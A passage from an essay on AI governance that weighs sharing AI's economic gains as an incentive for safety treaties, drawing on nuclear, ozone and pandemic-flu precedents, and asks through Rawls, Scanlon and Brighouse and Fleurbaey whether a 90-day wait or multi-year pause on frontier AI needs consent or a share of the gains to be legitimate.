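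One problem with offering access to AI as a reward for signing a treaty is that people can already download capable models for free. Dennis and colleagues concede that the market might spread AI's benefits without any special effort. Access to models too dangerous for general release would be more tempting, but a safety agreement should keep those models from spreading.

Money is the safest of the three because it doesn't give anyone a dangerous system, though a government could spend it on chips. Recipients can also use it for whatever they need most, such as clinics or roads. But it is hard to get rich countries to give it. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 met that target.

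### From sharing to bargaining

Several proposals tie these benefits to safety. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), published by an Oxford research group, defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Unlike the American schemes for sharing AI's gains at home, this one makes safety part of the arrangement. But the second and third pillars will often conflict, because some of the skills worth transferring are dangerous.

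*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a version of this idea in which the United States and its democratic allies lead a coalition. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and keep dangerous systems from spreading to countries outside the coalition. Sharing AI's benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation and attract new ones. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

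Such strategic sharing can benefit both sides. A rich country might pay $1 billion a year for commitments that it values at $3 billion and that cost the recipients $500 million. Because the offer doesn't depend on the rich country's generosity, it is more likely to survive a change of government. But a country that could realistically develop frontier AI, such as China, would give up much more and would probably ask for power as well as money, such as a vote on how the leading models are used.

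Members could also restrict trade with countries that refuse to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such a proposal and suggests that an agreement between the US and China could give other states a powerful incentive to sign. Both markets matter to almost every country, so the threat might work without costing much. But poor countries would then be joining to avoid losing trade, and they might comply only as far as they had to.

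Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit-sharing to strengthen the United States and China, because poorer countries will have to choose one of them as a supplier. They suggest that countries with something to bargain with, such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market, should set their own terms. A giver that can stop a benefit at any time can use that power to enforce a treaty, but also to extract unrelated concessions, so a cautious government may not want to rely on the benefit.

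### Nuclear power, the ozone layer and flu samples

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. Nearly every country joined. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. But the help may have encouraged the spread of weapons. India, which never signed, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann later found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. American alliances and pressure probably did more than civilian nuclear help to restrain countries such as South Korea and Taiwan.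 In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India anyway, which showed that a country could get the reward without joining the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful of the three precedents. It gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still did not join at first, because it asked them to give up cheap refrigerants after rich countries had done most of the damage. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and gave rich and poor countries equal representation on the committee that runs it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and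 scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040. It also helped that the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it and that chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

Poorer countries may stop cooperating when they expect nothing in return. Early in 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), after an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Other countries then had less warning of how the virus was changing. In 2011 governments agreed that companies using the WHO's flu network would help pay for it and set aside some vaccine for poorer countries. That deal covered only pandemic flu, and rich countries got most of the early Covid-19 vaccines. The WHO's pandemic agreement of May 2025 sets a target of 20%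 of production for the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Governments left the detailed terms for sharing samples and benefits to an annex, which they were still negotiating in 2026, and the agreement can't open for signature until they adopt it. Wiaterek and Snoeij conclude that such deals have usually failed to give poorer countries the promised benefits.

Of the three offers for AI, sharing resources is the most like nuclear assistance, because the shared resources can add to the danger. Paying countries for what a restriction costs them is closer to the ozone fund, but an official in 1990 could work out what it cost a factory to change refrigerants, whereas nobody can say how much a country loses by not developing frontier AI. Most refrigerants also had a harmless substitute, and frontier models don't. Poorer countries had some leverage over virus sharing and ozone, because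 Indonesia had the virus samples and China and India were about to make hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Few countries have as much to withhold in AI, apart from those with large markets or data centres.

A fund could use existing institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes running AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Its model is the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries. The paper also proposes "controlled" flows of computing power and algorithms across borders, which would recreate the problem with sharing nuclear technology unless the controls were much better than those on the Indian reactor.

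### Would voters in rich countries pay?

Surveys suggest that many voters in rich countries are willing to pay for policies that benefit poorer ones. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch asked 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Companies would buy permits to pollute, and the revenue would pay every adult in the world about $30 a month, enough to lift the 700 million poorest people out of extreme poverty. The researchers told respondents how much the typical person in their country would lose each month: about $85 in the United States and between about €5 and €25 in the European countries. About three quarters of the Europeans and 54% of the Americans supported the plan.

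The researchers checked whether people had overstated their support to sound generous. In one test, respondents saw a list of policies and reported only how many they supported, not which ones. Half of the lists included the global plan, so the difference in average counts showed how many people supported it without anyone having to admit to opposing it. The researchers found no sign that people had exaggerated. Majorities were also willing to sign a petition for the plan.

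These are good reasons to think the support is sincere, but it might not last if people actually had to pay. A loss of $85 a month comes to $1,020 a year, the same as the estimated payment to each American under the Sanders bill. If the $350 billion that his office expects the fund to pay out were divided equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43. That could matter to someone living on $3 a day, but an American politician would have to explain to voters why their payments were about $977 smaller.

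Another reason for doubt is that most French people rejected the carbon tax that Douenne and Fabre tested in 2019, although it would have left most of them better off. Yet France was one of the four European countries in the later survey, in which most people supported a plan that would cost them money. People may think a plan is fairer when the whole world pays, or find it easier to be generous when nobody is about to introduce the plan. Meanwhile, governments have been cutting foreign aid. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence. An AI fund would be easier to defend if voters saw it as buying their own safety. Pollsters could test that by describing the same payment once as aid and once as the price of a safety agreement.

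### Does the money reach the people?

Even if rich countries paid, the money would usually go to the government that signed the agreement, and its citizens might never see it. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers studied 22 countries that depend heavily on aid and found that when the World Bank sent them money, their deposits in offshore tax havens rose by about 7.5% of the aid. That figure leaves out any money that officials stole and spent at home or gave to their supporters.

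Cash sent directly to people's phones would avoid some of this, and charities already make such payments in several African countries. Dennis and colleagues note the objection that outsiders would be deciding how to distribute large sums within someone else's country. Direct payments would also weaken the incentive to join, since the government has to sign and enforce the treaty, and ministers may not give up an AI industry for money that bypasses them. A fund could split the money between households and public services, and publish what each region received.

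The other two kinds of benefit would reach the poorest people even less reliably. Chips and training would go first to software developers, and subscriptions to people who are already online. A study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that in sub-Saharan Africa, 47% of city dwellers have internet access, compared with 12% of people in the countryside. A farmer without a connection would get nothing from cheaper AI and could not say in an online survey whether they agreed to the bargain.

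## Does a safety measure need broad consent or shared gains to be legitimate?

Sharing AI's gains might persuade voters to support safety measures and other countries to sign agreements on them. A government might also owe people a share of those gains, and have no moral right to restrict AI at their expense until it provides one.

The argument for such a condition has four steps:

1. A costly rule is legitimate only if the people who bear its costs have good reason to accept it.
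2. An AI safety measure asks people to help protect the present social order, and some of them get little from that order.
3. These people have good reason to accept the measure only if it comes with a fair share of what it protects, including AI's gains.
4. A costly safety measure is therefore legitimate only if it offers them that share.

Step 1 is plausible if having good reason to accept a rule is different from actually accepting it. A chip smuggler's refusal to accept export controls doesn't make them illegitimate.

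Step 2 holds better for money than for lives, because an AI-designed virus could kill a tenant with no savings as easily as the landlord. Many people who get little from the present order would also lose little income from a measure such as a 90-day wait between models. The argument therefore applies only to people who both lose from the measure and get little from what it protects, such as a cancer patient without health insurance or a poor electrician who loses work on a cancelled data centre.

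Step 3 is the most doubtful. The electrician may well have a right to help with lost wages, but it doesn't follow that the electrician, let alone the whole public, has a right to a share of AI companies' profits. Three theories of what people owe each other might justify this step. They are easiest to compare when applied to the same measure, a five-year pause on frontier AI.

### Rawls: terms that people could keep

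In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Since they could end up in any position, they have to choose terms they could accept even in the worst one. Someone who agrees to terms they could not keep if things went badly is not agreeing in good faith.

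Rawls uses this idea against the principle that society should maximise average well-being. That principle could require people who already have little to accept worse prospects for their whole lives because others would gain more. He doubts that anyone could sincerely promise to put up with that.

A five-year pause could make a similar demand. Suppose it protected comfortable people's homes and pensions, while the electrician lost a house and got no help. People who knew they might end up in the electrician's position would hesitate to agree to it. A guaranteed minimum income would make the agreement easier to keep. This is the best support Rawls offers for step 3.

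But Rawls limits this argument in two ways. First, he says the problem would have to be waived if every option carried similar risks, and refusing a pause could also end in a result that nobody could accept, if AI killed everyone. Second, he excludes the sacrifices people make in a social emergency, when "all or some must pitch in for the common good". His principles are for the basic structure of society, which shapes people's prospects over a lifetime. They give the electrician a strong claim to a fairer economy, but not a right to have each safety law make it fairer. A restriction that lasted for decades would be different, because it would become part of the basic structure.

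### Scanlon: principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls an act wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a person cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else more heavily. Scanlon's test compares individuals' objections one at a time and never adds them up, so a million mild inconveniences cannot outweigh one death.

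In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) thinks that morality depends on the reasons people have, not on an agreement. He somewhat regrets having called his theory "contractualism", because the name suggests otherwise.

The strongest objection to a five-year pause probably comes from the seriously ill. Suppose that the pause lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by two percentage points, but raises one patient's risk of dying of disease by 30 points. Adding up everyone's risks would favour the pause, because healthy people vastly outnumber such patients, but comparing risks person by person favours the patient. An exemption for medical AI that cut the patient's extra risk to one point would greatly weaken the objection, while a yearly payment of $1,020, the estimate for the Sanders bill, would hardly weaken it. On this reading, Scanlon's test makes the pause conditional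 on relief for those who bear the heaviest burden, rather than on everyone sharing the gains.

The comparison changes if we judge people's objections by outcomes instead of risks. Someone who would die in a catastrophe without the pause has as strong an objection to going ahead as the patient has to waiting. Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about which comparison to use, and many now combine the two.

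Scanlon would also object to looking only at this one pause. The philosopher Derek Parfit read Scanlon's theory as requiring a man to give up an organ, and lose a few years of life, if it would give someone else many more years. Scanlon replies that we have to consider what it is like to live under a general principle. If people could demand organs whenever they would benefit more, nobody's organs would be secure, and even the recipient might have to pass the organ on. In the same way, a principle that lets governments delay dangerous technologies also protects the patient through all the years before the illness. That argument is reasonable for most people, but weak for a child who has been ill since birth.

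People can also reasonably reject a rule because it treats them unfairly, even if the unfairness does them no other harm. If a pause exempted one well-connected laboratory, every other laboratory and its customers would have grounds to complain, even if the exemption did no other harm.

### Brighouse and Fleurbaey: more say for those with more at stake

Ill people are a small minority, so the majority could easily ignore them in an ordinary vote. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should instead have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects their interests. They define interests broadly, to include health and freedom, so an investor would not get extra votes simply for owning more shares.

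Suppose 100 people vote on the five-year pause. Ninety would gain one unit of well-being each, and ten seriously ill people would lose 12 units each. The pause wins by 90 to 10 if votes count equally, but loses by 120 to 90 if they are weighted by how much each voter stands to gain or lose. If a medical exemption reduced each ill person's loss to five units, the pause would win the weighted vote by 90 to 50.

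The weights can also favour the worse off. If they are based on the square root of well-being, for example, the vote of a poor person who falls from 9 units to 5 has almost four times the weight of the vote of a rich person who falls from 100 to 96. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote according to their own interests, a weighted majority always chooses the option with the greatest total benefit, after allowing for any priority to the worse off. So their rule, unlike Scanlon's test, adds up gains and losses across people. If 990 people gained one unit each, the ten patients would lose the vote even without an exemption.

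The theory entitles people to a say but not to a payment, so a person with a large stake may still lose the vote and receive nothing. It therefore does not support step 3. It also gives less power to people with less to lose, which makes it harder to use on behalf of people with nothing to protect. But everyone has a life to lose in a global catastrophe, and the theory implies that votes should be equal where stakes are roughly equal.

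Those votes would have to be worldwide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour some kind of world government because so many decisions now have worldwide effects. By their standard, Congress alone could not properly decide whether to pause frontier AI or let it continue, since most of the people affected live outside the United States.

Measuring the stakes would be very hard, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit, and people would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, agree that people's votes should depend on how a decision affects them, but argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting the weights faces serious objections. Governments could roughly follow the idea without weighting votes, for example by giving patients' organisations seats on the body that oversees a pause.

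### The case against requiring a share

Governments do not normally pay people to stop endangering others. A driver who loses a licence for drunk driving gets no compensation, and other road users don't get a dividend. If training a frontier model seriously endangers the public, its developer has no claim to payment for waiting 90 days. An offer of money might even reduce support, because it could feel like a bribe.

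The comparison works less well for patients and electricians, who endanger nobody. But ordinary safety rules burden such people too. When inspectors close an unsafe factory, its workers lose wages. Many people would say the government should help the workers, but few would want the factory to stay open until that help arrives.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would cause a different problem, because any group could hold out for a better offer. In a passage reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), Rawls says that if people knew their own interests and had to agree unanimously, they could settle only a few obvious cases. He also discusses a trumpeter and a pianist who have to divide up the evenings on which they play. The trumpeter would rather have both play at once than neither, while the pianist would prefer silence. Because failing to agree would hurt the trumpeter less,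 one theory of bargaining gives him 26 evenings and the pianist 17. Rawls objects that this rewards the power to threaten, which has nothing to do with justice.

Consent to a safety measure could work the same way. People who expect to lose little in a catastrophe would mind a failed negotiation less, so they could demand more. An AI company that could move abroad might demand more still. Scanlon raises a related objection to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who thinks that moral rules must be justifiable to each person by that person's own values. On that view, Scanlon says, one person who thinks that others deserve no help could defeat a duty to help them.

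Defenders of the condition can reply that fairness, rather than bargaining power, should determine the share. This answers the objection about vetoes, but the size of the share then depends on a theory of economic justice and has little to do with the safety measure.

People not yet born cannot bargain. Rawls notes that if the people choosing principles know they are all alive at the same time, they can agree to save nothing for later generations, so he has to add further assumptions to prevent this. Scanlon's theory handles most cases better. A company that builds a power plant can ask whether people harmed by its radiation in a century could reasonably object. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that extinction is a problem for this approach, because if humanity dies out, there will be no future people to object. A dispute among living people over who gets what could therefore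 block a measure on which all later generations depend. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would make the whole electorate trustees for future people, but voters who want a cure soon may not be very reliable in that role.

Urgency is another reason not to wait. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, waiting three years for Congress to pass a wealth fund before adopting any safety rule would mean accepting a risk of about 3%. But governments are often tempted to extend emergencies. It is reasonable to impose a 90-day delay while legislators argue about who should pay, but a government that pauses AI for five years has plenty of time to help the people who lose from it.

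### Does AI development need consent?

Companies that build dangerous AI also impose risks on other people without asking them. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce large-scale risks, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be developed safely and controllably.

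The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes the proposal as simply requiring adequate safety measures (quoted in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin, 2026). But the second condition, public buy-in, goes further. Even if every scientist thought a system was safe, the ban would continue until the public wanted it. The statement does not define buy-in, which could mean anything from a favourable poll in one country to a worldwide vote.

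Alongside the statement, the Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October.

- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
- 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.
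- 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development of AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.

These results are good evidence that superintelligence lacked strong public support in the United States, though the institute organised both the poll and the statement. They are weaker evidence that people want a public veto. Someone who wants proof of safety may be content to let scientists decide once they have it. When the pollsters asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, narrowly ahead of national government agencies.

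The institute's leaders claimed more than the poll supports. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes the 31% who chose neither the fastest option nor either cautious one. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether this was OK and that the institute had, but the poll surveyed only 2,000 Americans.

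Even a sound poll would not settle who needs whose consent. If both building superintelligence and banning it required broad consent, one of them would still go ahead while people made up their minds, so there has to be a default.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path. He wants nothing from aviation, but falling debris could kill him. A follower of Scanlon can justify this risk to him by saying that he benefits from a general principle that leaves people free to live as they choose, even when this puts others at a small risk. Many people who expect AI's gains to go to others are in Jeb's position. This justification works for aviation because the risk to people on the ground is tiny, but it would not work for a technology with a 1% chance of killing everyone, since few people would accept a principle that let private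 companies take such risks whenever they expected to profit.

Whether AI companies need public consent should therefore depend on the size of the risk. If Barnett is right that the risk is very low, they need no more permission than airlines do. If it is anywhere near 1%, they should need public consent before going ahead. When experts disagree this much, it seems fair to start with the burden of getting consent on the developers, because they create the danger and know most about it. A pause is also easier to reverse than extinction, although the deaths of patients during a pause can't be reversed either.

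This suggests that the demand for shared gains is better directed at AI developers than at safety measures. Many people think that compensation is part of what justifies risky activities, a view that *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines. On that view, AI developers owe the public something for exposing it to danger, whereas a government that reduces the danger does not. The developers would have to pay in advance, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate. But payment would not amount to consent, because anyone who refused the money would face the same risk as everyone else.

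### Fair costs without a general share

A middle view is that a safety measure needs a fair procedure and a fair division of its burdens, but need not give people a share of AI's gains. Scanlon comes close to this view when he discusses pollution. He argues that if people need some common practice to prevent serious harm, and they have widely adopted one that is not "unnecessarily burdensome or unfair", breaking it is wrong. The practice need not be the best possible one or make everyone better off. A 90-day wait could meet this standard if it bound every leading company and still allowed medical work.

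No such practice exists yet, and Scanlon thinks that people then have a duty to help establish one, beyond following the rule in private. A company that quietly delayed its own models would therefore do less than it should. One that publicly delays its models and asks for a law that binds its rivals, as Anthropic does, comes closer to meeting the duty.

People may still have a right to some of AI's gains for other reasons. Rawls thinks that society should allow inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least. If AI makes a few people very rich, this principle gives poor people a claim on the money whether AI advances quickly or slowly. A government that adopted a 90-day wait and shared nothing might be treating poor people unjustly, but the injustice would lie in how it taxes and spends, so repealing the wait would not fix it.

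The table shows what each view implies for a short wait and a long pause, assuming that both would reduce a serious danger.

| View | 90-day wait between models | Multi-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| People must get a fair share | Mostly legitimate without one, since few poor people would bear much cost | Not legitimate until the poor people who pay for it get a share |
| Preventing danger requires no payment | Legitimate | Legitimate for as long as the danger lasts |
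| People should have a say in proportion to their stakes | A national legislature might do, if it hears from patients | Seriously ill people and other countries need real power over the decision |
| Procedure and costs must be fair | Same wait for every company, published reasons, medical exemption | Also help for workers who lose jobs, more medical research and regular votes on renewal |
| Developers need the public's consent | The public does not have to approve the wait | The pause continues until the public agrees to end it |

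All five views can accept a well-designed 90-day wait, so people who disagree about economic justice could still support one. The views diverge over a multi-year pause, where requiring fair procedure and fair costs seems the most defensible position. That position accounts for the electrician's loss without leaving everyone in danger until Congress reforms the economy. Giving everyone a share of the gains might still help a long pause last, because people who receive something may support it for longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls wanted just institutions to endure through the willing support of the people who live under them.

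No way of sharing the burdens of the pause is entirely fair to a patient who would die during it, because a government can spread a financial loss across the population but not a death. It therefore owes such patients a pause no longer than safety requires, and a real say each time it considers an extension.
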